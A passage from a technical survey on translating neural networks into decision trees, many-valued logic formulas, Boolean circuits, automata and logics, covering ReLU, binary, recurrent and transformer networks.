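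A sigmoid unit with weight w on an input then behaves like a sharp test on a value with a standard deviation of about 1.7/w. The AND unit becomes the rule "x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5", with an uncertainty of 0.85 in the sum. The iris condition becomes a test of whether the sepal width is below zero, using a measurement that is typically off by about a metre. This is more informative than "not greater than approximately 137.500", because readers can easily see that such a measurement is nearly useless. However, the uncertainty is fictitious if the inputs are exact, and a hidden unit with many inputs still tests a weighted sum.

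None of the sigmoid translations carries over directly to ReLU networks. The interactive-or requires an invertible activation function, but ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input. For example, applying ReLU to each number in the pairs (3, −1) and (3, −2) gives (3, 0) both times, but applying it to their sums gives 2 and 1, so no operator can compute the activation of the sum from the separate activations. More recent translations, such as the one in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026), build formulas using the fixed operators of established fuzzy logics.

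## ReLU and binary networks as trees, formulas and circuits since 1998

ReLU networks are easier to turn into rules than sigmoid networks because a ReLU network applies the same linear formula to all inputs with the same activation pattern. A decision tree can therefore match the whole network by testing which units are on and then applying the formula for that pattern.

### One leaf for each activation pattern

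The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1)

has one input and two hidden units. Two units have four conceivable activation patterns, but only three of them can occur:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x ≤ 1 | x |
| on | on | x > 1 | 2 − x |
| off | on | none | |

The last pattern is impossible because it would require x to be at most 0 and also greater than 1, so the tree has only three leaves. It first tests whether x exceeds 0 and returns 0 if it does not. If x does exceed 0, the tree tests whether x exceeds 1, returning 2 − x if it does and x if it does not. The tree equals the network on every real number.

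With several inputs, a unit is on when a weighted sum of them exceeds some constant, so the tree needs oblique tests such as "2x₁ − x₂ > 3". In a deeper network, the test for a unit also depends on the branch. For example, suppose we feed f(x) into a further unit, ReLU(f(x) − 0.5). Where f(x) is 0, this unit is always off. Where f(x) is x, it is on if x exceeds 0.5, and where f(x) is 2 − x, it is on if x is below 1.5. The unit therefore becomes a different test in each of these last two branches, and the tree now has five leaves out of eight conceivable patterns.

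*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) turns this into a general construction. Applying ReLU to a number amounts to multiplying it by 1 or 0, so for each activation pattern the network is a product of matrices, which multiplies out to a single matrix applied to the input. The tree has one level for each hidden unit. After each layer, the construction computes a new matrix for every branch, which gives the tests for the next layer. The same steps work for convolutional networks and networks with skip connections. Aytekin acknowledges that several earlier papers had found overlapping results for ReLU networks.

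In Aytekin's first example, a network with four hidden units learns the function x² from 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.3 where a ReLU would output 0. The full tree has 16 leaves, but many of its questions are redundant. For instance, there is no point in asking whether x is below 0.32 once we know that it is below −1.16. Removing such questions leaves five leaves:

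| Inputs | Output |
| --- | --- |
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This tree is readable, and it reveals flaws in the network that a test score would not. Aytekin points out that the network did not learn the symmetry of x² and is less accurate far from zero. At x = 10 it outputs about 32 instead of 100. The table also shows that the output is negative between about −0.12 and 0.21, although x² is never negative.

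Aytekin's paper claims the equivalence for every activation function, but for smooth ones it holds only nominally. Aytekin treats a curve as a piecewise linear function with infinitely many pieces, so a single sigmoid unit gives the tree infinitely many branches. Aytekin concedes that this "might not be a useful result" and suggests replacing the curve with a few simpler pieces, which makes the tree finite but only an approximation of the original network.

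### How many leaves the tree has

A ReLU network with m hidden units has at most 2ᵐ activation patterns. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already makes the full tree intractable, unless most of its leaves are impossible or unused.

How many are impossible depends heavily on the number of inputs. With one input and one hidden layer, each unit switches at a single point, so 64 units give at most 65 patterns. With two inputs, each unit switches along a line in the plane. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and so cuts at most k regions in two. Adding these up gives at most

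1 + m + m(m − 1)/2

regions, which is 2,081 for 64 units, compared with 2⁶⁴ or about 18 billion billion conceivable patterns. But with 64 inputs all the patterns can occur, because each unit might depend on a different input. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so this argument does nothing to shrink its tree.

Depth can also produce many regions, even with a single input. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) uses a function g that rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then falls linearly back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying g twice gives two peaks, and applying it three times gives four. A chain of ten copies has 20 hidden units but 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1, and a tree with a linear formula at each leaf needs a leaf for every piece.

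Few measured counts exist to compare with these bounds. *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) reports 638, 156 and 50 regions for three networks, each with seven inputs and five hidden layers of seven units. The 35 hidden units in each network have about 34 billion conceivable patterns, so a tree can be far smaller than the bound. The comparison understates the gap, because the counts treat regions where the output unit is clipped at 0 or 1 as separate. However, these counts are weak evidence about large trained networks, since the weights were random and Preto and Finger single out these three of their 700 networks only because a technical condition failed for them.

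### Leaves that no training example reaches

Aytekin's second example is a network that separates two classes of points arranged in half-moons. Some leaves of its tree contain no training data. Aytekin suggests that, if an application permits it, one could delete these leaves and treat any input that would reach them as invalid.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, turn this idea into an algorithm called RENTT. To avoid constructing unused leaves, it runs the training examples through the network, collects their activation patterns layer by layer, and creates branches only for the patterns it finds. Aytekin's derivation represents an activation function by its slope alone, which fails for a function that stays at 1 for large inputs, because its slope there is 0. Monke and colleagues fix this by also storing an offset in the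 tree.

Monke and colleagues used classification data on irises, diabetes and cars to compare RENTT with an exact method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2020. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, and the older method's to the power 19. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units, Monke and colleagues estimate that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and the older method around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. RENTT would still need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

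They call the resulting tree an exact equivalent and report that its outputs match the network's to machine precision. The two are equal for every input whose activation pattern occurs in the training data, including untested inputs, because each leaf's formula holds throughout its region. But the equality is limited to these regions, which together may cover much less than the set of possible inputs.

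Suppose all training inputs for f lie between 0.2 and 3. RENTT would build the leaves for x and 2 − x but not the one for 0, so the tree would have no leaf for an input of −3. The tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples. The iris data set contains 150 flowers, so its tree has at most 150 leaves, however large the network is. Comparing the tree with the network on the training data cannot reveal the missing leaves, because RENTT has built all the leaves those examples need.

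The share of training examples with a unique activation pattern is a standard estimate of how often new inputs from the same source will have an unseen pattern. If 400 out of 1,000 examples have unique patterns, about 40% of new inputs will probably fall outside the tree. Monke and colleagues note that one can add branches later for new patterns. The tree stays correct as it grows, but nobody can inspect the missing rules in advance, and unfamiliar inputs are often the ones people worry about.

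Even the leaves that exist can be hard to read because each test may involve every input. Monke and colleagues admit that their trees may be too complex to understand, and condense them into scores for the importance of each input. When the right scores were known, their scores matched them, while those from popular methods such as LIME and SHAP did not. Still, a score based on a leaf's linear formula applies only within that leaf. For example, the output of f rises with x at x = 0.99 but falls at x = 1.01.

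### From trees back to networks

The reverse translation runs into a different limit. A tree that returns 0 if x is below 1 and 1 otherwise jumps at x = 1. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot equal this tree on all real numbers. It can only come close, for example with a steep ramp:

ReLU(k(x − 1) + 1) − ReLU(k(x − 1))

This network matches the tree except between 1 − 1/k and 1, where its output rises from 0 to 1. A larger k shrinks this interval but never eliminates it. Trees derived from ReLU networks avoid the problem because the formulas of neighbouring leaves give the same value at their shared boundary, as x and 2 − x do at x = 1.

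If the inputs are whole numbers, the ramp lies between two possible inputs, so k = 1 is enough to make the network equal the tree. Otherwise the network needs a threshold on its output. The label "1 if x − 1 is at least 0, otherwise 0" matches the tree exactly.

A ReLU network with a thresholded output cannot match every rule exactly at the rule's boundaries. Suppose an output above 0 means label 1. Because the network is continuous, a positive output stays positive for all sufficiently close inputs. The rule "x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5" gives 1 at (0.6, 0.5) but 0 at points just above it, so no network with this threshold can match it. If we replace "≤" with "<", the rule applies exactly when the smaller of x₁ − 0.5 and 0.5 − x₂ is positive, and a ReLU network can compute the smaller of two numbers a and b as a − ReLU(a − b). The change affects only inputs with x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, but exact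 equality depends on which label the rule gives them.

### Formulas whose truth comes in degrees

A tree lists the linear pieces of a network one by one, whereas a logical formula can build them up from smaller parts. The natural logic for this is that of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

not x = 1 − x

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)

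x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

If x and y are 0 or 1, then ⊕ is the ordinary "or" and ⊙ the ordinary "and". But joining two half-true statements with ⊙ gives a completely false statement, and joining them with ⊕ gives a completely true one. Joining a statement to itself can also change its truth value, because x ⊕ x is min(1, 2x), which is greater than x whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1.

ReLU networks can compute all three operations. For example, x ⊙ y is ReLU(x + y − 1), and x ⊕ y is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). Every formula can therefore be turned into a ReLU network with integer weights that computes the same function. In 1951 Robert McNaughton proved that a function from n numbers between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1 has such a formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces whose coefficients are all integers.

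The function g meets these conditions, and its formula is

(x ⊕ x) ⊙ not (x ⊙ x)

When x is at most ½, the first part is 2x and the second is 1, so the result is 2x. When x is greater than ½, the first part is 1 and the second is 2 − 2x, so the result is 2 − 2x. In ordinary logic the formula would be the contradiction "x and not x", and here too it is false when x is 0 or 1. But it is completely true when x is ½, so a fair reading is "x is about half true".

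Castro Peña and Trillas (1998), in *The logic of neural networks*, connected this logic with multilayer networks by proving that the networks are equivalent to linear combinations of Łukasiewicz formulas. Multiplying formulas by arbitrary numbers and adding the results is not an operation of the logic, however, so their theorem does not turn a network into one formula. *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics* (2016) works with a closer match, in which each logical operation is a single unit. The units use the truncated identity, which clips a weighted sum z to the range from 0 to 1:

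clip(z) = min(1, max(0, z))

### Extracting one formula from a whole network

In their 2024 paper, Zhang and Bölcskei extract a single formula from a ReLU network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. If the weights are whole numbers, their method has three steps:

1. Replace each ReLU unit with clipped units. If a unit's weighted sum never exceeds 2, for example, then ReLU(z) = clip(z) + clip(z − 1).
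2. Turn each clipped unit into a formula by splitting off one copy of an input at a time. If r is the rest of the sum, then clip(r + x) = (clip(r) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(r + 1).
3. Substitute the formulas for each layer into those for the next.

For g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2ReLU(2x − 1), the first step gives clip(2x) − clip(2x − 1). The second step turns these two units into x ⊕ x and x ⊙ x. The output unit clips the difference of its two inputs, and clip(a − b) is a ⊙ not b, so the third step gives the formula for g, (x ⊕ x) ⊙ not (x ⊙ x).

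If the absolute values of a unit's weights add up to m, the second step can produce a formula with up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, which is more than a million for a unit with weights 10 and −10. The length also depends on how the network computes its function. A chain of s copies of g yields a formula of length 4ˢ, or 1,024 when s is 5. A network with one hidden layer can compute the same function, but the length of its formula grows like 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹, or 2⁶⁴ when s is 5.

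Zhang and Bölcskei generated random formulas, built deep networks from them, and recovered formulas of almost the same length. This shows that the extraction preserves structure built into the weights. They conclude that a deep network can preserve logical structure in the data it learned from, but their experiments do not show that training puts that structure into the weights.

Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, so the logic needs more operations. For rational weights, Zhang and Bölcskei let formulas divide a truth degree by any whole number, and for real weights, they let formulas multiply it by any number between 0 and 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* instead adds a constant for every rational truth degree, such as "true to degree 0.3". It also allows inputs and outputs of any size, but because truth degrees cannot exceed 1, the formula equals the network only after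 rescaling.

The method for rational weights works in principle for any network on a computer, because computers store weights as fractions. But it replaces a unit with as many copies as the common denominator of its weights. A 32-bit weight between ½ and 1 can have a denominator of 2²⁴, which would turn one unit into about 16.8 million.

### Short formulas and hard questions

Preto and Finger avoid this growth with two tricks. The first is to rescale each hidden unit instead of copying it, as others do. If a unit's output is at most M, they divide its weights and bias by M, so that the output stays between 0 and 1, and multiply the next layer's weights on that output by M to compensate. The rescaled network has the same number of units and computes the same function.

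The second trick is to define fractions indirectly. Plain Łukasiewicz logic cannot express x/3, because its coefficients are whole numbers. But one can introduce a new variable z and require that

z ⊕ z ⊕ z = x  and  z ≤ ⅓

The first condition forces z to be x/3 whenever x is below 1. If x is 1, any z from ⅓ upwards satisfies the first condition, but the second allows only ⅓. Another side condition defines the constant ⅓ as the only degree t for which t equals not (t ⊕ t). Further conditions link the output of each unit to the inputs of the next layer, so no formula has to appear twice.

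The result is one formula plus a list of side conditions, and its size grows polynomially with the size of the network. For random networks with 500 hidden units, the program took less than five seconds on average. The equality theorem covers any network with rational weights, but the program rounds the weights to fractions of limited size, so it produces an exact description of a slightly different network.

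Preto and Finger recommend these formulas for proving properties of networks, but acknowledge that large formulas may be unreadable. The proofs can also be hard to find. Deciding whether some input satisfies a Łukasiewicz formula is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A tree may be huge, but it is easier to check once built, because a program can go through its leaves one at a time.

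Several formulas can describe the same function, which raises the question of how they are related. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, prove that two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the laws of the logic can turn one network's formula into the other's. The theorem excludes certain degenerate networks and uses extended sets of laws for rational and real weights. One of the laws is

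x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z

Both sides add three numbers and cap the total at 1, but a network built from the left side first caps y + z, while one built from the right side first caps x + y. Extracting a formula from a trained network therefore gives one of many equally exact descriptions, and which one depends on how the network is wired.

### Training networks to be formulas

Another approach is to train the network so that a short formula can be extracted from it. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, from September 2026, trains clipped units while pushing every weight towards −1, 0 or 1. If p of a unit's weights are 1, n are −1 and the rest are 0, the unit is a logical "and" when its bias is 1 − p and an "or" when its bias is n. Inputs with a negative weight are negated in the formula.

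The paper extends this scheme to deeper networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that adds them has two weights of 1, so a bias of −1 makes it an "and" and a bias of 0 makes it an "or", whatever the layer has learned. This guarantees that the connections between layers are readable, but it doesn't guarantee that the layers themselves are.

Units with other biases fit neither pattern, and for these the paper searches for the closest approximation. An exact formula always exists, though, as long as the weights and bias are whole numbers. For example, clip(x + y + z − 1) is neither an "and" nor an "or" of its inputs, but Zhang and Bölcskei's second step turns it into

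((y ⊙ z) ⊕ x) ⊙ (y ⊕ z)

On inputs of 0 and 1, this is the M-of-N rule "at least two of the three".

In experiments on six data sets, the paper counts only one formula as readable without approximation. It comes from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots:

not (body shape ⊕ jacket colour)

Even this formula matches the network only when the inputs are 0s and 1s. If y stands for the expression in brackets, the network computes not (y ⊙ y), and the paper simplifies y ⊙ y to y. That is correct if y is 0 or 1, but if y were 0.75, the network would output 0.5 and the simplified formula 0.25. Since MONK-3 describes each robot with 0s and 1s, the simplification does not change the result there.

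The formula classifies 97.2% of the test cases correctly, and the paper attributes the errors to noise in the data. The problem's true rule, which its designers published, explains them better. A robot belongs to the class if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. If the formula's two inputs stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket, it captures the first half of the rule and misses the second. It then misclassifies only the robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, which make up ¼ × ⅓ × ⅓, or 2.8%, of all robots. Because the formula describes the network faithfully, it also shows which part of the rule the network failed to learn.

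Forcing weights to be whole numbers seems to reduce accuracy considerably. The best training method for each data set averaged between 60% and 71% accuracy over ten runs. One run on heart disease produced a formula that reached 85% using only five of 22 inputs. But "and" in this formula is stricter than a reader might expect. Part of the formula uses it to join "no high blood pressure", "no abnormal heart tracing during exercise" and "no blocked vessels". If each of these is true to degree 0.6, a doctor might call the combination fairly true, but in the formula it is completely false.

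### Binary networks compiled into circuits

If all inputs are 0 or 1 and every unit applies a threshold, the network computes a Boolean function. Such binary networks resemble those of McCulloch and Pitts, and listing the output for every combination of inputs is again a correct translation, but impractical when there are many inputs. Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile binary networks into special kinds of Boolean circuit that make many questions about the networks easy to answer.

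The simplest kind is an ordered decision diagram. It works like a decision tree that always tests the inputs in the same order, except that branches merge when the rest of the calculation is the same. For example, a unit that fires if 2a + b + c is at least 2 can be represented by three tests instead of a table of eight rows. The diagram tests a first, and if a is 1, the unit fires. If a is 0, the diagram tests b, and if b is 1, it tests c. In that case the unit fires only if b and c are both 1.

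Once the diagram exists, a program can answer questions about all inputs without trying them one by one. It can count the inputs that make the unit fire by adding up the branches, four with a = 1 and one with a = 0, for a total of five out of eight. It can also check whether a rule is equivalent to the network by comparing their diagrams, because equal functions have identical diagrams if the tests are in the same order and all possible merges have been made. The rule "a, or both b and c" passes this check.

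It can also measure robustness, the smallest number of inputs that must change to change the output. For this unit, that number is two when all inputs are 1 and one in the other seven cases, so the average is 1.125. Shi and colleagues computed such averages for networks that recognise handwritten digits and found that two networks can both be very accurate on test images but differ greatly in robustness.

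Compiling a single unit takes little computation if the weights are small whole numbers, because the diagram only has to track the running total, and branches with the same total can merge. With 256 inputs, as in an image of 16 by 16 pixels, and weights of 1 or −1, each stage has at most 257 totals, so the whole diagram has fewer than 66,000 tests.

A network is harder to compile, because the diagram may have to represent the totals of all hidden units at once. Ten hidden units of this kind have up to 257¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations of totals. Often most of these combinations merge or never occur, and Shi and colleagues obtained compact circuits for the networks in their experiments. But no compiler can be fast for every binary network unless P equals NP, because a fast one could be used to decide quickly whether any given network ever outputs 1, which is an NP-complete problem.

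For some small networks, every equivalent ordered diagram is enormous. One example is a network with 80 hidden units that checks whether each row and each column of a 40 by 40 grid of inputs contains exactly one 1. One hidden unit per row fires if the row contains at least one 1, and one per column fires if the column contains at most one. The output unit fires if all 80 do, which happens only when the grid contains exactly 40 ones, one in each row and column.

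Now take any valid grid and stop the diagram when it has read 20 of the 40 ones. Two valid grids can share a branch at this point only if their first 20 ones occupy the same rows and the same columns. Otherwise, the first part of one grid and the second part of the other would combine into an invalid grid that the diagram accepts. At most 20! × 20! valid grids can therefore share a branch, and there are 40! valid grids, so the diagram has at least

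40! / (20! × 20!) ≈ 138 billion

branches, whatever the order of the tests. The rule it represents is still "exactly one 1 in every row and every column", which fits on one line because its vocabulary includes counting.

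## Recurrent networks, transformers and formal languages since 2018

Trees, formulas and circuits for ReLU and binary networks take a fixed number of inputs. A network that reads sequences accepts inputs of any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs even if the alphabet has only two symbols. In general, no finite set of tests can cover them all, so researchers have looked for other ways to compare these networks with automata, formulas and programs.

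### Learning an automaton from the network's answers

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that identifies an unknown finite automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the unknown automaton accepts a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the unknown one and, if it isn't, returns a string on which the proposed automaton is wrong. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network to answer these queries.

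Suppose a network has learned parity, so that it accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string, which the network rejects, and then queries 0 and 1. The network rejects 0 but accepts 1, so 1 must lead to a second state. The strings 10 (accepted) and 11 (rejected) determine the transitions from that state, and L* proposes the correct two-state automaton after five membership queries.

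To answer a membership query, one runs the network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder. The sigmoid parity network with H = 5 also answers those five queries correctly, but it fails on long alternating strings. The correct answer to the equivalence query is therefore "no", and the learner needs one of those strings as a counterexample.

Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples by dividing the network's internal states into cells. Earlier extraction methods did this too, but Weiss and colleagues begin with a single cell and split it only when they have to:

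1. Follow strings through the proposed automaton and the network at the same time.
2. If the two label a string differently, return it to L* as a counterexample.
3. If two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the automaton, find an ending that the automaton accepts after one string and rejects after the other. Add it to both strings and run them through the network.
4. If the network contradicts the automaton on either of these longer strings, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the cell is too coarse, so split it.
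5. Stop when no conflicts remain or time runs out.

Every counterexample is genuine because the network itself has labelled it, so the method can refute an equivalence. Every state of the extracted automaton also reflects a real difference in the network's outputs, which addresses Kolen's objection that clustering finds an automaton in any network. But reaching step 5 without conflicts does not prove equivalence, since the search may have missed some disagreements.

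Extraction works well when the network has learned a small automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on random regular languages, and in 36 cases extraction finished within 30 seconds and recovered exactly the language used to generate the training data. In another case it produced a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

The method also exposed errors in networks that had seemed perfect. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within half a minute, the search found that the network also accepts 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 correct answers limit the error rate to about 0.15%, but only for strings like those in the test. The invalid test strings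 were valid addresses with up to nine characters altered.

Weiss and colleagues could not find out what this network had learned instead. After three minutes, L* produced a candidate automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings.

A second network learned to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters, and made no errors on some 44,600 training strings. No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every nesting depth. After each counterexample, L* produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, until the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

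### Linear recurrent networks and weighted automata

For one kind of recurrent network the equivalence is exact. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, study second-order networks, the design that Omlin and Giles used, but with the identity as the activation function instead of a sigmoid. With two input symbols, the hidden units h change according to

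h ← x₀M₀h + x₁M₁h

where M₀ and M₁ are matrices of weights. When the network reads a 0, x₀ is 1 and x₁ is 0, and when it reads a 1, it is the other way round. Each symbol therefore multiplies h by its own matrix.

A weighted automaton also keeps one number for each state, multiplies this list by the matrix for each symbol it reads, and outputs a weighted sum at the end. Every weighted automaton with n states is therefore equivalent to a linear second-order network with n hidden units, and the reverse holds if the inputs are discrete symbols encoded as above.

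For example, a network can keep its first hidden unit at 1, add it to the second unit for every 1 in the input and subtract it for every 0. The second unit then holds the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. With a threshold on the output, the network recognises strings with more 1s than 0s, which no finite automaton can do. The equality assumes exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the count cannot rise above 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

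In this linear case, a finite test covers the infinite domain. Suppose two such machines have n and m states. Running them side by side gives a combined list of n + m numbers, and the difference between their outputs is a linear function of that list. Consider all the lists that strings of length k or less can produce. As k grows, the number of linearly independent lists either rises at each step or stops rising for good, and it cannot exceed n + m. So if the outputs agree on every string shorter than n + m symbols, they agree on every string. For two machines with two states each and an alphabet of two symbols, checking 15 strings is enough. The argument applies to the raw outputs, not to labels after a threshold.

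The states of the automaton need not mean anything. Rabusseau and colleagues note that any invertible change of coordinates gives another network with the same outputs. They also use the equality to apply a learning method for automata to networks, and the method is guaranteed to find the right network if it has enough data. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Li, Precup and Rabusseau, 2020) extends the method to much larger problems.

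### Why no algorithm can compare them in general

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a recurrent language model with nonlinear (ReLU) units assigns every string the same weight as a given probabilistic automaton. The proof assumes that the network's weights are rational numbers and that it computes with unlimited precision.

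With unlimited precision, a single hidden unit can store a string of any length as the base-4 digits of a number, much as Hitzler and colleagues encoded infinitely many truth values in one number. The unit can then serve as a stack, and two stacks are enough to simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera use a network that simulates a program, with one unit that stays at 0 until the program halts.

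The network assigns weights to strings of a's. As long as the halting unit is 0, "another a" and "end of string" each have probability ½. If the program halts, the probability of another a rises to ⅔. A one-state automaton that always gives both options probability ½ therefore assigns the same weights as the network if and only if the program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

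The theorem rules out a general procedure, but not a proof about a particular network, such as the one for the parity network with H = 8. The theorem also assumes unlimited precision. A network that stores each number in a fixed number of bits has finitely many internal states, so it is a finite automaton, and algorithms exist for comparing finite automata. This helps little in practice, because 50 hidden units of 32 bits each can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states.

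Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that approximate equivalence is decidable if both models give probabilities that add up to 1. An algorithm can check whether any string's probabilities differ by more than c by comparing strings one by one until each model has given them a total probability of at least 1 − c. No remaining string can then have a probability above c in either model, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. This test reveals little about long strings, whose probabilities are tiny. The problem is NP-hard even with a limit on string length, and it remains so for networks that store each number in two bits.

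### Transformers as formulas

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes all the positions in a sequence in parallel. At each position, an attention head scores the positions it can attend to, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. In ordinary softmax attention, the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so each of those positions gets a positive weight. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately.

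Theorems relating transformers to logic assume different simplifications of this design. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, prove that every transformer of a certain kind has an equivalent formula and that every formula has an equivalent transformer. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, do the same for another kind. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, prove only that every log-precision transformer has an equivalent formula.

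| | Attention | Precision | Source of word order | Logic | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | one position only | exact | masking | temporal logic with "since" and "until" | both |
| Li and Cotterell | softmax | fixed | masking | temporal logic with only "earlier" | both |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | softmax | grows with input length | position embeddings | first-order logic with "most" | transformer to formula |

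Yang and colleagues study transformers with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or rightmost. Strict masking lets each position attend only to positions on one side of it. With no other information about positions, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages describable with "or", "followed by" and "not", but without Kleene's repetition. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form such a language, because they are the non-empty strings of a's and b's that do not begin with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. Parity is regular but not star-free.

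The proof goes through a small programming language called B-RASP, whose variables hold "true" or "false" for each position. An instruction either combines values at the same position or looks up a value at the first or last visible position that meets some condition, as a hard attention head does. Take brackets that are balanced and nested at most two deep. A B-RASP program can first mark every bracket that is directly next to its partner, then check that the remaining brackets alternate. On the string (())() it computes:

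| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
| Next to its partner? | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Last unmarked bracket before it | none | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| First unmarked bracket after it | ) | ) | ) | none | none | none |
| Passes? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A marked bracket passes. An unmarked "(" passes if the next unmarked bracket is ")", and an unmarked ")" passes if the previous one is "(". The program accepts a string if every bracket passes. In ((())), which is three deep, only the middle pair is marked, so the first bracket fails because the next unmarked bracket is another "(". The same few instructions work for strings of any length.

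In the temporal logic, a formula is true or false at each position. "φ since ψ" is true if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held at every position in between. "False since a" means the previous symbol is a, because "false" never holds and so no position can lie in between.

Small changes to the idealised transformer change which languages it can recognise. In standard transformers a position can also attend to itself, and with hard attention this makes it impossible to tell ab from aab. Adding certain position embeddings lets the transformer recognise strings of a's with even length, though still not parity.

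Li and Cotterell keep softmax attention but fix the precision of the numbers. If a head spreads its weight over too many positions, each weight rounds to 0. These transformers are equivalent to formulas whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". Such formulas can express that the first symbol is a (somewhere earlier there is an a with nothing before it), but not that the last symbol is a. The corresponding automata can never return to a state they have left. An automaton can check the first symbol by moving once and staying there, but to check the last symbol it has to switch back and forth.

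To turn a formula into a transformer, Li and Cotterell have to work around the vanishing weights. Suppose weights vanish as soon as a head attends to more than one position, and *a* occurs at positions 2, 3 and 6. A head that attends to every earlier *a* gives the right answer at position 3, but from position 4 onwards it attends to at least two positions, so its weights vanish and it detects nothing. A second head attends to each earlier *a* where the first head detected one. Only position 3 qualifies, so the second head gives the right answer from position 4 onwards, and joining the two heads with "or" gives the right answer everywhere.

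Training results agree with the theorem. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On each of five languages inside the class, the best of 15 runs scored 100%. On seven languages outside it, the best runs scored between 52.1% (parity) and 90.0%, although LSTMs reached 100% on all twelve. Vanishing weights cannot explain these failures, because the strings were too short for any weight to round to 0. The perfect scores are no better evidence of equality than the email network's perfect scores.

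Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for a head to give every position equal weight. They prove that every such transformer is equivalent to a single sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers that works for inputs of any length. One such sentence describes a string of a's followed by the same number of b's: at least half the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), first-order logic without majority quantifiers can express transformers with hard attention but not those with softmax attention.

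This theorem limits what transformers can compute, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences have no equivalent transformer. Their model of precision is still the more realistic one at ordinary input lengths. They calculate that a head can spread its weight evenly over about 67 million positions in a common 16-bit format, but over only 2,048 in an 8-bit one.

Like other class-level results, these theorems do not identify the formula that a particular trained model computes. The transformer that scored 64.8% on the last-symbol language meets Li and Cotterell's assumptions, so it is equivalent to some formula in their logic. We know from the test score alone that this formula is not "the last symbol is a".

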